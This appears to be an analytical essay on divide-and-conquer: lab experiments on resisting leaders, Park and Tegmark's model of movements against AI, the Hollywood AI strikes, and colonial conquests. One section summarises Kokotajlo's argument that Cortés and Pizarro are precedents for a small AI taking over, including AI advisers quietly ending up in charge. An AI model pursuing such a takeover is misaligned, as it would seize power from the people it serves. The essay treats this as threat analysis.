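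If fighting together is effective and brings few losses, the bystander joins in even when the danger is small. If it would bring very heavy losses, the bystander stays out even when the danger is large. Between these extremes both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on what everyone expects. Expectations matter partly because they affect what the bystander can infer from an attack. An attacker who goes ahead despite expecting to face both victims is probably very aggressive, so the bystander has more reason to think it will be attacked next. An attack is weaker evidence of aggression when the attacker expects an easy surrender.

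### Leaders and victims in the laboratory

Researchers can't assign rulers to countries at random, but they can run a similar experiment with students. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) analysed the choices of 522 people at an American and an Australian university, who played a game for cash in groups of three. One player in each group was the leader. If he took nothing, he got 6 points and the other two got 8 each. If he took from one player and shared a little with the other, he got 8, the victim got 2 and the favoured player got 9.

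The other two then decided at the same time whether to resist, which took 1 point from each person who did. If both resisted, the leader got 0 and they got 7 each. If only one resisted, she lost her point and the leader kept what he had taken. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Person 1" so that nobody would feel obliged to rebel.

The leader could also take from both players, which gave him 12 and left them with 2 each. The players then faced an easy stag hunt, in which each gained by resisting if the other had more than a one in six chance of resisting too. When leaders tried this in the first ten rounds, both players resisted 69% of the time. Leaders soon learned, and after those rounds more than 95% of attempts to take anything targeted only one player.

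Joint resistance is much harder to organise when the leader shares his gains. The favoured player gets 9 by doing nothing and 7 by helping the victim defeat the leader, so a favoured player who cares only about money will never help. The victim knows this and has little reason to resist. Joint resistance therefore depends on favoured players who will give up some money to stop the leader.

Cason and Mui varied how long a group stayed together. They also let some pairs send each other one nonbinding message before deciding, to say whether they intended to resist. The leader couldn't see the message. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning the game.

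| How long groups stayed together | Both resisted, no messages | Both resisted, with messages | Leader took something, no messages | Leader took something, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 8 rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Random length, 8 rounds on average | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |
| 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |

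The first two columns cover only rounds in which the leader took from one player and shared with the other. They understate how much resistance achieved, because groups that resisted successfully early on often faced no further attempts, so the later attempts come mostly from groups that had failed to stop earlier ones. How often leaders took something is a better guide to the effect of resistance.

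Without messages, leaders took something at least two-thirds of the time, however long the groups stayed together. Only the 50-round groups had a clearly lower rate than groups that changed every round. Staying together gives players a reason to help each other, but it also lets the leader punish a favoured player who resists by making her the next victim. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader took something in at least six rounds, only the favoured player resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader then made her the victim.

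Cason and Mui tested this explanation by shuffling the two players' labels every round, so the leader could see that someone had resisted but couldn't identify that person in later rounds. In eight-round groups without messages, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, and the share of favoured players who resisted rose from 12.8% to 30.2%. Only the leader's ability to identify resisters had changed, so this is good evidence that fear of becoming the next victim had held people back.

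Messages helped players resist together, but a victim's message had little effect unless the favoured player sent one too. When only the victim announced that he would resist, both players resisted less than 4% of the time. When only the favoured player announced it, both resisted 12% to 33% of the time, depending on how long groups stayed together. When both announced it, both resisted 48% to 70% of the time. Victims almost always want help, so the other player learns nothing new when one asks for it. A favoured player who cares only about money has no reason to encourage resistance, so if she does, she probably means it.

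Players chose their own messages, so the differences between these percentages partly reflect who sent each message. But Cason and Mui decided which groups could send messages, and leaders took less often in the groups that could, under every arrangement. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the rate of joint resistance ranged from 0% to 89% across the 50-round sessions with messages. Cason and Mui had found earlier that messages reduced taking when people played with strangers, and Rigdon and Smith replicated that result in 2010.

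The students risked a few dollars, while people who resist a real ruler may risk prison, so rates of resistance outside the lab could be lower. Real groups can also say much more than "I will resist", which might raise those rates, but a real ruler may read their messages. Cason and Mui mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to register under their real names, and they plausibly suggest that rulers who divide their subjects have a strong reason to want such rules.

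### Defences against a divider

Each of the divider's tactics calls for a different defence. If the danger is a rumour, the groups need a private way to talk, and the group that the divider favours has to use it. A strike fund also helps. If the fund raised the result of striking alone from 0 to 2, the pilots would strike whenever they thought the mechanics were more likely than not to join them. But the fund would not stop a bribe of 1.1, because a union that took the bribe and stayed at work would get 4.1, compared with 4 if both unions struck.

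The best defence against bribes and selective threats is a rule that makes the divider treat everyone alike. An airline that had to offer both unions the same terms would pay 2.2 instead of 1.1, and neither union would lose by accepting. A constitution that required equal tax rates would remove the punishment in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Posner and colleagues apply their theory to labour law, which has such rules. In the United States, an employer whose workers have chosen a union generally may not bypass it to make separate deals with some of them.

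An outsider trying to divide a group can't single out the people who resist if he can't tell who they are. This is one reason to hold strike votes by secret ballot. The secrecy protects workers only during the vote, because everyone can later see who is on the picket line.

Groups can also arrange to need fewer allies to win. Suppose the airline has three unions and any two can ground its planes. If the airline pays one union 1.1 to accept the cut, the other two can still win, so it must pay a second. A movement that fails whenever one member leaves is much cheaper to defeat than one that can lose a member and still win.

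The same defences would also protect a cartel. The authorities would find it harder to break up if its members could talk in private, compensate each other and hide who had confessed, which is why competition law forbids much of this.

### What a divider needs

An outsider who wants to divide a group must be able to single out one part of it for a payment or a threat. Leaders in the laboratory could do this, and they did far better by taking from one player than from two. An airline that could only raise or lower everyone's pay at once could not offer the pilots anything it didn't also offer the mechanics.

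The groups must also be unable to make binding agreements with each other. In the experiment, joint resistance gained the victim 5 points and lost the favoured player 2, but the rules gave him no way to commit to compensating her. If he could have signed a contract to pay her 3 for helping, he would have ended with 4 points instead of 2, and she with 10 instead of 9. The leader could have offered her more, but only enough to raise her total to 11, because taking from the victim earned him just 2 points more than taking nothing. The victim could have raised her total to 12.

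Some real groups can do better. According to Cason and Mui, after several American airlines used the bankruptcy courts to impose concessions on particular unions, some of the unions joined forces across companies and occupations as Airline Workers United. But a contract depends on a court to enforce it. Under Mobutu, a promise between two groups of his opponents would have been worth little, because he could have punished them for making it.

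An outsider can divide groups that don't dislike each other. The students in the experiment knew each other only by their labels, and leaders divided them anyway. Hostility can make groups easier to divide. If the pilots so disliked the mechanics that a joint victory was worth only 3.5 to them, a payment of just over 0.5 would buy them off, and without a payment they would strike only if the chance of the mechanics joining was above 6/7. But a divider may not want the hostility to go too far. A ruler who lives by taxing farmers and cattle owners loses income if they burn each other's crops and kill each other's herds.

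## A model of divide and conquer in resistance to AI

Park and Tegmark built a mathematical model of when people whose jobs seem safe for now join the resistance to AI, and what happens if they don't. For example, an accountant who thinks his work is safe for another ten years may leave illustrators to resist alone. In the model, one movement wants to restrict AI to uses that assist workers without replacing them, and an opposing movement tries to prevent such restrictions. Park and Tegmark call them the "pro-human movement" and the "AI replacement movement" (in some figures, the "anti-human movement"). "Restrictors" and "developers" are fairer names, because an economist who thinks automation will make most people richer is unlikely to consider herself anti-human.

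### One battle at a time

The restrictors consist of *m* separate parts and the developers of *n*. The developers are *s* times as strong in total, where strength includes money, people, public support and morale. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and one part from each side fights at a time. A battle might be a lawsuit, a contract negotiation or a vote on a new law.

One part of the restrictors has strength 1/*m*, and one part of the developers has strength *s*/*n*. Each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its strength in that battle, so the restrictors win with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

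The battles work like a series of bets between two gamblers, who stake one coin at a time until one of them is broke. The restrictors start with *m* coins and the developers with *n*. To win overall, the restrictors must get *n* battles ahead, while the developers need to get only *m* ahead. The restrictors' chance of overall victory is

*q* = [1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*] / [1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m*+*n*)]

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *sm* = *n*, when every battle is a toss-up.

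The table gives some results when the developers have ten parts.

| Parts of the restrictors | Each battle, developers 4 times as strong | Overall | Each battle, developers equally strong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.60 | 91% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.39 | 83% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001 | 67% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.000001 | 50% | 0.50 |

Splitting the movement makes each part weaker but gives the developers more parts to beat. When the developers have ten parts and the two sides are equally strong overall, a united movement wins 91% of its battles but is finished if it loses the first. Two halves win only 83% of theirs, but they can survive an early defeat, which raises the movement's overall chance of winning from 90% to 96%. Against developers who are four times as strong, splitting in two cuts the chance of winning each battle from 71% to 56%, and having a second part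 doesn't make up for that. Full unity becomes better than splitting in two once the developers are about two and a half times as strong as the movement.

Splitting helps the restrictors in the equal case only because the developers are so divided. If the developers were undivided, splitting the restrictors in two would lower their chance from 0.50 to 0.43, because each half would face an opponent twice its size.

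The developers' unity matters just as much. United restrictors facing an opponent four times as strong have a 0.60 chance of winning if that opponent is split into ten parts, but only 0.20 if it is united. In this model, the dispute over regulation between the two networks of AI super PACs should therefore help people who want much tighter limits than either network does.

Park and Tegmark prove that if the developers are strong enough, the restrictors do best united and every further split makes things worse for them. They extend the proof to a version in which luck can play a larger or smaller part in each battle, but how strong the developers must be depends on how much luck matters. For example, when the developers have ten parts and four times the restrictors' strength, raising the luck parameter *R* from 1 to 10 makes each battle close to a coin toss. Restrictors split into five parts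 then have a 0.23 chance of overall victory, compared with 0.14 if united, because being able to lose a few battles helps them more than being slightly stronger in each.

Nobody knows what *R* is for lawsuits or elections, and *m* and *s* would be hard to measure too. PauseAI, the residents of Box Elder County and a union of screenwriters might belong to one movement, or to separate movements that want different things. The model is useful for seeing why unity might matter, but its probabilities aren't forecasts.

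### Whether to pay for unity

Suppose the restrictors have two parts that could merge into one, and the developers have ten parts and four times the strength. Merging raises the restrictors' chance of victory from 0.39 to 0.60, but each member must give up *c* up front. If the restrictors win, the member gains *b* every year from then on. The model discounts a gain *t* years away by multiplying it by e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the discount rate, so these gains are together worth *b*/(e^*r* − 1) today.

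A member agrees to go from *m*₀ parts to a smaller number, *m*₁, if

[*q*(*m*₁) − *q*(*m*₀)] × *b*/(e^*r* − 1) > *c*.

Say that victory would save the accountant $10,000 a year in income. If *r* is 0.05, this is worth about $195,000 to him today. Merging makes victory 21 percentage points more likely, so he should be willing to pay up to about $42,000 for it. Park and Tegmark define five attitudes that could stop him:

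- Myopia, or caring little about the future. If his discount rate were 0.5, he would pay at most $3,300.
- Naivety, or underestimating the harm. If he thought AI would cost him only $500 a year, his limit would be about $2,100.
- Collaborationism, or expecting to gain if the developers win. This makes *b* negative, so he would refuse to unite even if it were free.
- Defeatism, or thinking the developers are almost unbeatable. If he believed they were 20 times as strong, merging would add only about one chance in 2,000, which is worth less than $100 to him.
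- Complacency, or thinking the developers are weak. If he believed the two sides were equally strong, he would calculate that merging lowers the chance of victory from 0.96 to 0.90, and would refuse even if it were free.

Most of these results follow almost directly from the definitions. Anyone who values a prize more will give up more for a better chance of winning it, so examples of myopic people who stay out of a campaign do little to confirm this particular model.

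The labels also imply that refusal is a mistake, which it may not be. Park and Tegmark's examples of collaborationists include AI specialists with annual salaries of up to $900,000, who plainly gain from the developers' success. A patient who hopes AI will find a treatment for her disease might also be right to want the developers to win. And a defeatist is wrong only if the developers can be beaten.

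### What the model leaves out

In the model, the parts can merge only if every member agrees, so a single person who expected to profit from AI could block a merger. Real organisations seldom give each member a veto. When the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, voted on its contract after the 2023 strike, it reported 78.33% in favour on a turnout of 38.15%. Fewer than a third of eligible members therefore voted yes, but the contract covered everyone.

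But the same assumption makes unity easier in two other ways. First, nobody incurs *c* unless everybody does, so the accountant never risks resisting alone, which was the only obstacle in the stag hunt between the airline's two unions. Second, he can't benefit from other people's unity without joining them, although he could in a prisoner's dilemma and often can in real life. That possibility gives him a reason not to join even if he is patient, well informed and confident of success.

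Nobody in the model divides the developers' opponents either, and the developers can't bribe, threaten or mislead anyone. The model shows why developers would gain if their opponents split up, but Park and Tegmark's evidence that developers might cause the split comes from what people in the AI industry have said.

They match each of the five attitudes with quotations. For complacency, they cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". For naivety, they quote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said people would remain the "apex species". Their example of a collaborationist is the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who thinks people should welcome AI as their successor. For defeatism, they quote Sam Altman's remark that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

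Park and Tegmark admit that such remarks don't prove an intent to divide anyone. The remarks also don't show that anyone was divided. Altman's and Sutton's seem at least as likely to alarm a listener as to discourage one. Ng made his by 2016, years before image generators threatened illustrators. LeCun expects AI to remain subordinate and Sutton expects it to take over, so any common plan to divide their critics did not include a common message, and it is simpler to suppose that each man said what he thought.

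### Cases chosen to fit

The paper's corporate history is more persuasive on motive, because it shows that companies paid to change what the public blamed for waste. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created the nonprofit Keep America Beautiful, which ran advertisements telling Americans that people start pollution and people can stop it. Plastics manufacturers later set up a group to promote recycling, although scientists they had commissioned warned in 1973 that sorting plastic was "infeasible".

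Park and Tegmark argue that both campaigns split environmentalists between those who wanted to pick up litter or recycle at once and those who saw this as a distraction from making less packaging. They may be right, but they offer no measure of the split, and a campaign can mislead people without dividing them. If every environmentalist in America had believed in plastic recycling, the movement would have been united and the manufacturers would still have benefited.

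Their three military cases are about concentrating force. In 1796 Napoleon, with 38,000 men, defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by attacking them separately. In the Western Desert campaign that began in 1940, 36,000 British-led troops routed 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support each other. The Ottoman Empire lost the First Balkan War of 1912–13 after dividing its armies. But it lost to the Balkan League, a coalition of four states, so this is also a case of a coalition defeating a single empire.

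Park and Tegmark call this "preliminary corroboration", which is about right, because they picked cases in which the divided side lost. A proper test would list wars or campaigns regardless of who won, measure how divided each side was, and check whether the more united side won more often.

One of their contemporary examples has a similar problem. In 2022 some digital artists wanted to fight AI image generators immediately, while others thought the threat was overhyped. A year later the generators were much better, and many artists had lost income. Park and Tegmark think the artists probably missed opportunities by delaying. But they did so only if acting earlier would have worked, and the first lawsuits were not encouraging. In 2023 the judge in one case said he was inclined to dismiss nearly all of the artists' complaint, though they could file it again.

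An activist trying to help artists that year also struggled to find lawyers willing to take on AI companies. Park and Tegmark suggest that more lawyers would help if they realised that AI threatens their own jobs. Some might, but others may have refused because they expected to lose, which would be a sound professional judgement rather than a sign of disunity.

### Present harms and future harms

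All the restrictors in the model want the same outcome, but real critics of AI often want different things. An illustrator may want payment when a company trains AI on her drawings, whereas a campaigner who fears human extinction wants nobody to build the most powerful systems. A deal to pay illustrators would satisfy her without addressing the campaigner's concern. They could still unite, but one of them might have to give up their reason for joining the fight.

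This difference has become a public quarrel. One side stresses the harm AI does now, such as making biased decisions, spreading misinformation and taking jobs, while the other stresses the harm it may do later, up to killing everybody. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, also cites a Washington Post piece that called the danger to human existence "purely hypothetical".

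Those who stress present harms argue that AI companies talk about extinction because, as a commentary in Flux puts it, warning about a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from the companies than dealing with the harm they already do.

Park and Tegmark suspect the opposite trick. They quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said in an interview that the existing misuse of AI would be a big challenge "regardless of whether there is an existential crisis" later on. They think this can be read as playing down future risks so that people who are not yet affected wait and see. Combined with the theory that talk of future risks distracts critics from present harms, this means that anything an AI executive says about risk can look like an attempt to divide them.

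The quarrel doesn't fit well with the model's distinction between current and future victims. A campaigner who fears extinction may be a programmer whose job is already at risk, and a researcher who studies biased algorithms may have a secure post at a university. These two disagree about which danger is real or urgent, whereas the illustrator and the accountant face the same danger at different times.

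### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments that tested the complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. To keep the writing style consistent across these groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how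 much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Instead, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. It rose by less in the third, and that rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

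The evidence against a large distraction effect is good, though a small one remains possible. A possible sign of distraction appeared in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*P* = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce.

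Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and thought those harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

These experiments don't show whether extinction talk distracts a government. A survey respondent can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has less time for bias if it also discusses extinction. The main results also come from ratings people gave after reading a few headlines, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage.

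Even so, the findings remove one reason for the two sides to be enemies. If warnings about extinction don't make the public care less about lost jobs, each side can campaign without undermining the other. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". On the forum LessWrong, where many people worry about extinction, the essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the result, but called it "beyond obnoxious" that Hoes had described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" in a post announcing the study.

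A campaigner who wants to recruit the accountant may do better to talk about present harms than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the threat relates to their own lives. They report that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, and their paper is a preprint. Their claim is compatible with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, since a headline can make someone more worried without getting him to attend a meeting.

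### The Hollywood strikes

In 2023 American screenwriters and actors went on strike against the film and television studios, with AI and pay among the main disputes. The writers' strike lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), and the actors' lasted 118. The two strikes overlapped for almost eleven weeks.

The writers won rules that still apply. According to the Writers Guild of America West, a company can't treat AI output as the work of a writer or make a writer use AI. It must tell a writer if material it gives her came from AI, and it can't give her an AI-generated script and pay her only for a rewrite. The guild did not win a ban on training AI with members' scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids this.

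Park and Tegmark treat the strikes as a success for early, joint resistance. They quote Justine Bateman, a member of both unions, who said during the strike that this was the last time any of them would have leverage and that they wouldn't have it in three years. They also think the writers' contract helped the actors get theirs.

The case supports part of their argument, since two groups made heavy sacrifices at the same time and both won protection from AI. But the groups never merged in the model's sense. They had separate unions and contracts, and the writers went back to work six weeks before the actors did. The strikes also can't show whether people who feel safe will help people who don't, because AI threatened both professions at once and both had their own grievances about pay.

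It isn't obvious who was on which side. The unions were fighting the studios, which don't make the leading AI systems. Bateman predicted that AI companies would eventually take the studios' business, and Park and Tegmark suggest that the studios should have joined their writers and actors against a common threat. On that view, the strikes were a conflict among the restrictors. A studio that expects to save money by using AI might disagree.

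### What has happened since

The contracts came up for renewal in 2026, three years after Bateman said the leverage would be gone. This time nobody went on strike. The writers reached a deal within weeks of starting talks, according to Fortune (2026), and members ratified it with 90.38% in favour.

According to the WGA's summary, the deal keeps all the AI protections of 2023 and adds one. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers. This right is weak, because the studios refused to promise any payment, which had been a key demand, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The duty to notify covers licences to third parties for publicly available systems, according to Mondaq's *AI Stays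 At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, so a studio that trained its own private system apparently wouldn't have to notify the guild.

The actors' main worry had shifted to synthetic performers, AI-generated characters who aren't copies of any real person. Many people expected the union to demand that studios using one pay a fund the amount a human would have earned. This was known as the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised synthetic actress. The studios would not consider it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. They agreed instead not to give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play unless it adds "significant additional value" and they have bargained with the union first. If the talks fail, the union can ask an arbitrator to award damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

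The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the strength of this protection will depend on the first few arbitrations. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told AFP that the protection falls short of a complete ban but is "a very strong disincentive" (TAG24, *Hollywood studios and actors' union agree to new AI protections*), though he has an interest in praising a deal he negotiated. He also credited the 2023 strikes with making the studios more cooperative.

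So Bateman was too pessimistic about 2026, at least about the contract terms. The protections survived and grew a little, even though AI had improved a great deal. But the studios turned down the proposals that would have cost them most, and since the unions didn't strike, nobody found out how much leverage they had left. According to the WGA's summary, the industry has also contracted and there are fewer jobs, and a rule against replacing writers with AI doesn't help writers whose shows no longer exist.

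Fewer members voted, too. About 4,700 writers voted in 2026, down from roughly 9,000 in 2023, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. Turnout among actors fell by half, to 19.25%. This could be complacency in Park and Tegmark's sense, but people also have less reason to vote on a contract that nearly everyone supports.

In October 2026 the writers', actors', directors' and musicians' unions jointly filed a brief supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of its articles to train AI. In the model, a low *c* makes members more willing to unite, and signing a brief costs them far less than five months without pay, though it also puts less pressure on the other side. The new contracts run for four years instead of the usual three, at the studios' request, so the writers and actors will next renegotiate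 their AI terms in 2030.

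## What conquest and war show about divided societies

In their disputes with the unions, Hollywood's studios wanted cheaper scripts and performances, but an invading army can take far more from people who fail to act together. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the best-known case.

### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, were the strongest power in the region. Their island capital, Tenochtitlan, led an alliance of three cities that collected tribute from several million people. The capital was in ruins a little over two years after Cortés landed.

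Spaniards made up a tiny part of the army that took Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital. Cortés wrote to his king that he began the final siege in 1521 with 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, gives a range of 80,000 to 200,000 for his Indigenous allies, which would make the Spaniards about 1% of the force or less. Kokotajlo took his figures from Wikipedia, and nobody at the time counted the allies carefully. But historians such as Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall agree that most of the people who defeated the Mexica were Indigenous. Hassig argues in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* that Spanish horses and guns could break an enemy formation, but the Spaniards were too few to exploit the gap without allied warriors.

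Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had surrounded and cut off from trade in salt and cotton. Its armies fought him in September 1519, but its leaders then decided he would be more useful as an ally.

From then on it is hard to say who was using whom. In October the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans massacred many people in Cholula, a city that had recently gone over to the Mexica. Cortés claimed he had discovered a plot. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans had more to gain from the killing than Cortés did, because it gave them a friendly government next door. In Texcoco, one of the three ruling cities, a prince named Ixtlilxochitl had lost a dispute over the throne to a brother whom the Mexica supported. He also joined Cortés, and the Spaniards launched their boats against Tenochtitlan from Texcoco.

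The Tlaxcalans had an excellent chance to get rid of the Spaniards in July 1520, after the Mexica had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, where some leaders wanted to kill them. The other leaders prevailed, and later Tlaxcalan accounts say that they demanded a share of the spoils and freedom from tribute in return.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. This is true for many of the allies, but Tlaxcala did better than most. Charles Gibson's history, *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century*, describes how Tlaxcala kept an Indigenous government under the Spanish crown, which promised in 1535 never to hand it over to a private lord. When 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle the northern frontier in 1591, they bargained for the right to ride horses and carry arms. Tlaxcala still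 lost its independence and had to pay tribute after all, and epidemics killed most of its people.

In 1519 the peoples of central Mexico could have destroyed Cortés's 500 Spaniards by acting together, but old hostilities stopped them. It's less clear that division decided who ruled Mexico in the long run, because smallpox arrived in 1520 and Spanish ships kept coming. A united Mexico might have beaten Cortés and lost to another invader twenty years later.

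### Why the conquistadors' own quarrels didn't ruin them

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, is interested in Cortés as a precedent for an AI takeover. He adds Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three started with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and had better technology and diplomacy than their opponents, but not vastly better. He infers that a small AI might take over the world without inventing anything miraculous. For example, people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, then discover that the advisers were in charge. He says that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI.

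Kokotajlo also points out that the conquerors were themselves disunited, which is a difficulty for the view that disunity explains these conquests. Cortés had sailed in defiance of the Spanish governor of Cuba, who sent an army twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, beat the new arrivals and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler allied with some of the Spaniards against the rest and ended up dominant.

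He answers that the conquistadors were more cunning and that they were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". The second part is close to circular, because unless we specify beforehand which kinds of unity matter, we can describe any winner as united in the right ways.

Local rulers tried to exploit the Spaniards' divisions. Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés, reports that the Mexica emperor Moctezuma exchanged gifts and messages with Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés. The scheme failed because Cortés defeated Narváez in a surprise night attack. In Peru, Manco Inca, who had rebelled against the Spaniards, took in several fugitives from the losing side of their civil war. They murdered him, apparently hoping to earn a pardon.

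Dividing an enemy requires having something to offer defectors, which may explain better than cunning why Cortés succeeded at it and the Mexica did not. Cortés could offer Ixtlilxochitl victory over his brother in a city where he would go on living. A Spaniard who deserted to the Mexica would have had to spend his life among strangers, with no hope of enjoying his gold in Seville. It was also difficult for the Mexica to make a Spaniard an offer, because Malintzin, who translated Cortés's conversations with them, worked for Cortés.

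Infighting was also more dangerous for the Mexica than for the Spaniards. When one conquistador killed another, the survivor still wanted to conquer the country and more Spaniards arrived by sea, but the Mexica could not replace Tenochtitlan. A group with reserves abroad can survive infighting that would destroy a group without them, so the number of quarrels within a group is a poor measure of its vulnerability.

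### Peoples without a king to capture

The Inca empire was bigger than the Mexica's and more centralised. Pizarro reached it in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after the emperor Atahualpa had defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa at a meeting and took him hostage. For months he gave orders to the empire through his captive, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Indigenous allies. The Spaniards had seized the centre of the empire in about a year, although resistance lasted much longer. According to Kokotajlo, Manco Inca's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spaniards didn't complete their control until 1572.

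The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, had no emperor and no capital. Separate kin groups chose war leaders when they needed them. In 1553 Mapuche fighters killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. In 1598 they killed another governor, and over the next few years forced the Spaniards to abandon their towns south of the Biobío river. Spain agreed in 1641 to treat the river as a frontier. The Chilean army occupied the region between 1861 and 1883, more than three centuries after Valdivia's campaign.

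The lack of a ruler helped the Mapuche because nobody the Spaniards could capture had the authority to surrender for everyone, and a group that made peace bound only itself. The Spaniards used Mapuche allies against other Mapuche, but winning over one group did not give them control of the rest.

Still, the contrast has other possible explanations. Mapuche country had no silver mines comparable to Peru's, so Spain had less reason to pay for a long war there. The Mapuche also had time to acquire horses and learn how Spaniards fought, while the Spaniards captured Atahualpa in one afternoon. And a lack of central rule didn't always protect people. The Taíno of Hispaniola lived under several separate chiefs when Columbus arrived in 1492, and within a few decades conquest, forced labour and disease killed most of them.

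The Inca and Mapuche were also divided in different ways. The Inca had just fought a civil war between two large camps over one throne, which is close to what economists mean by polarisation. The Mapuche had many small groups, which is nearer to fractionalisation. These cases suggest that division helps a conqueror most when there is also a central institution he can seize and rule through. They are enough to reject the claim that more division always makes conquest easier, though two or three cases can't establish a rule.

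### Divisions that outsiders produced

Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan were rivals before Cortés arrived. In much of Africa, by contrast, economists have found evidence that division followed the arrival of outsiders.

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, 2011) examines whether the slave trades still affect how much people trust each other. Between 1400 and 1900, traders shipped about 12 million Africans across the Atlantic and millions more across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Many of the captors were Africans, so people living through the trades had good reason to be wary of their neighbours. About a fifth of the freed slaves interviewed in nineteenth-century Sierra Leone said that relatives or friends had sold or tricked them.

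Nunn and Wantchekon estimated how many people each ethnic group had lost to the slave trade, relative to the size of its land, and compared these estimates with a 2005 survey of roughly 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Members of the groups that had lost the most had less trust in relatives, neighbours, people of their own and other ethnicities, and local government. Trust was roughly a tenth to a sixth of a standard deviation lower in groups whose losses were one standard deviation larger. The effect is modest, but the transatlantic slave trade had ended more than a century before the survey.

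Groups whose members already distrusted each other might have been easier to raid. To address this possibility, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast. Groups near the sea lost more people for a reason unrelated to how trusting they were, and the effect remained when the economists used only the differences in losses explained by distance. Distance from the coast might affect trust in other ways, such as through trade in ordinary goods, so they looked for the same relationship between distance and trust in Asia and did not find it.

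They also separated the history of a person's ethnic group from the history of the place where the person lives. The group's history had at least twice as much effect. This suggests that people learn mistrust largely from their families and take it with them when they move.

Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou (2016) studied another kind of division, the splitting of ethnic groups by national borders, in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*. European governments drew most of Africa's borders in the late nineteenth century with little idea of who lived where, and some borders cut through ethnic homelands. The Maasai, for example, ended up partly in Kenya and partly in Tanzania. Of the 825 homelands on a map of precolonial Africa, roughly 230 were split. Split homelands were larger and contained more water, but split and unsplit groups otherwise looked much alike, so comparing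 them is a reasonable substitute for an experiment.

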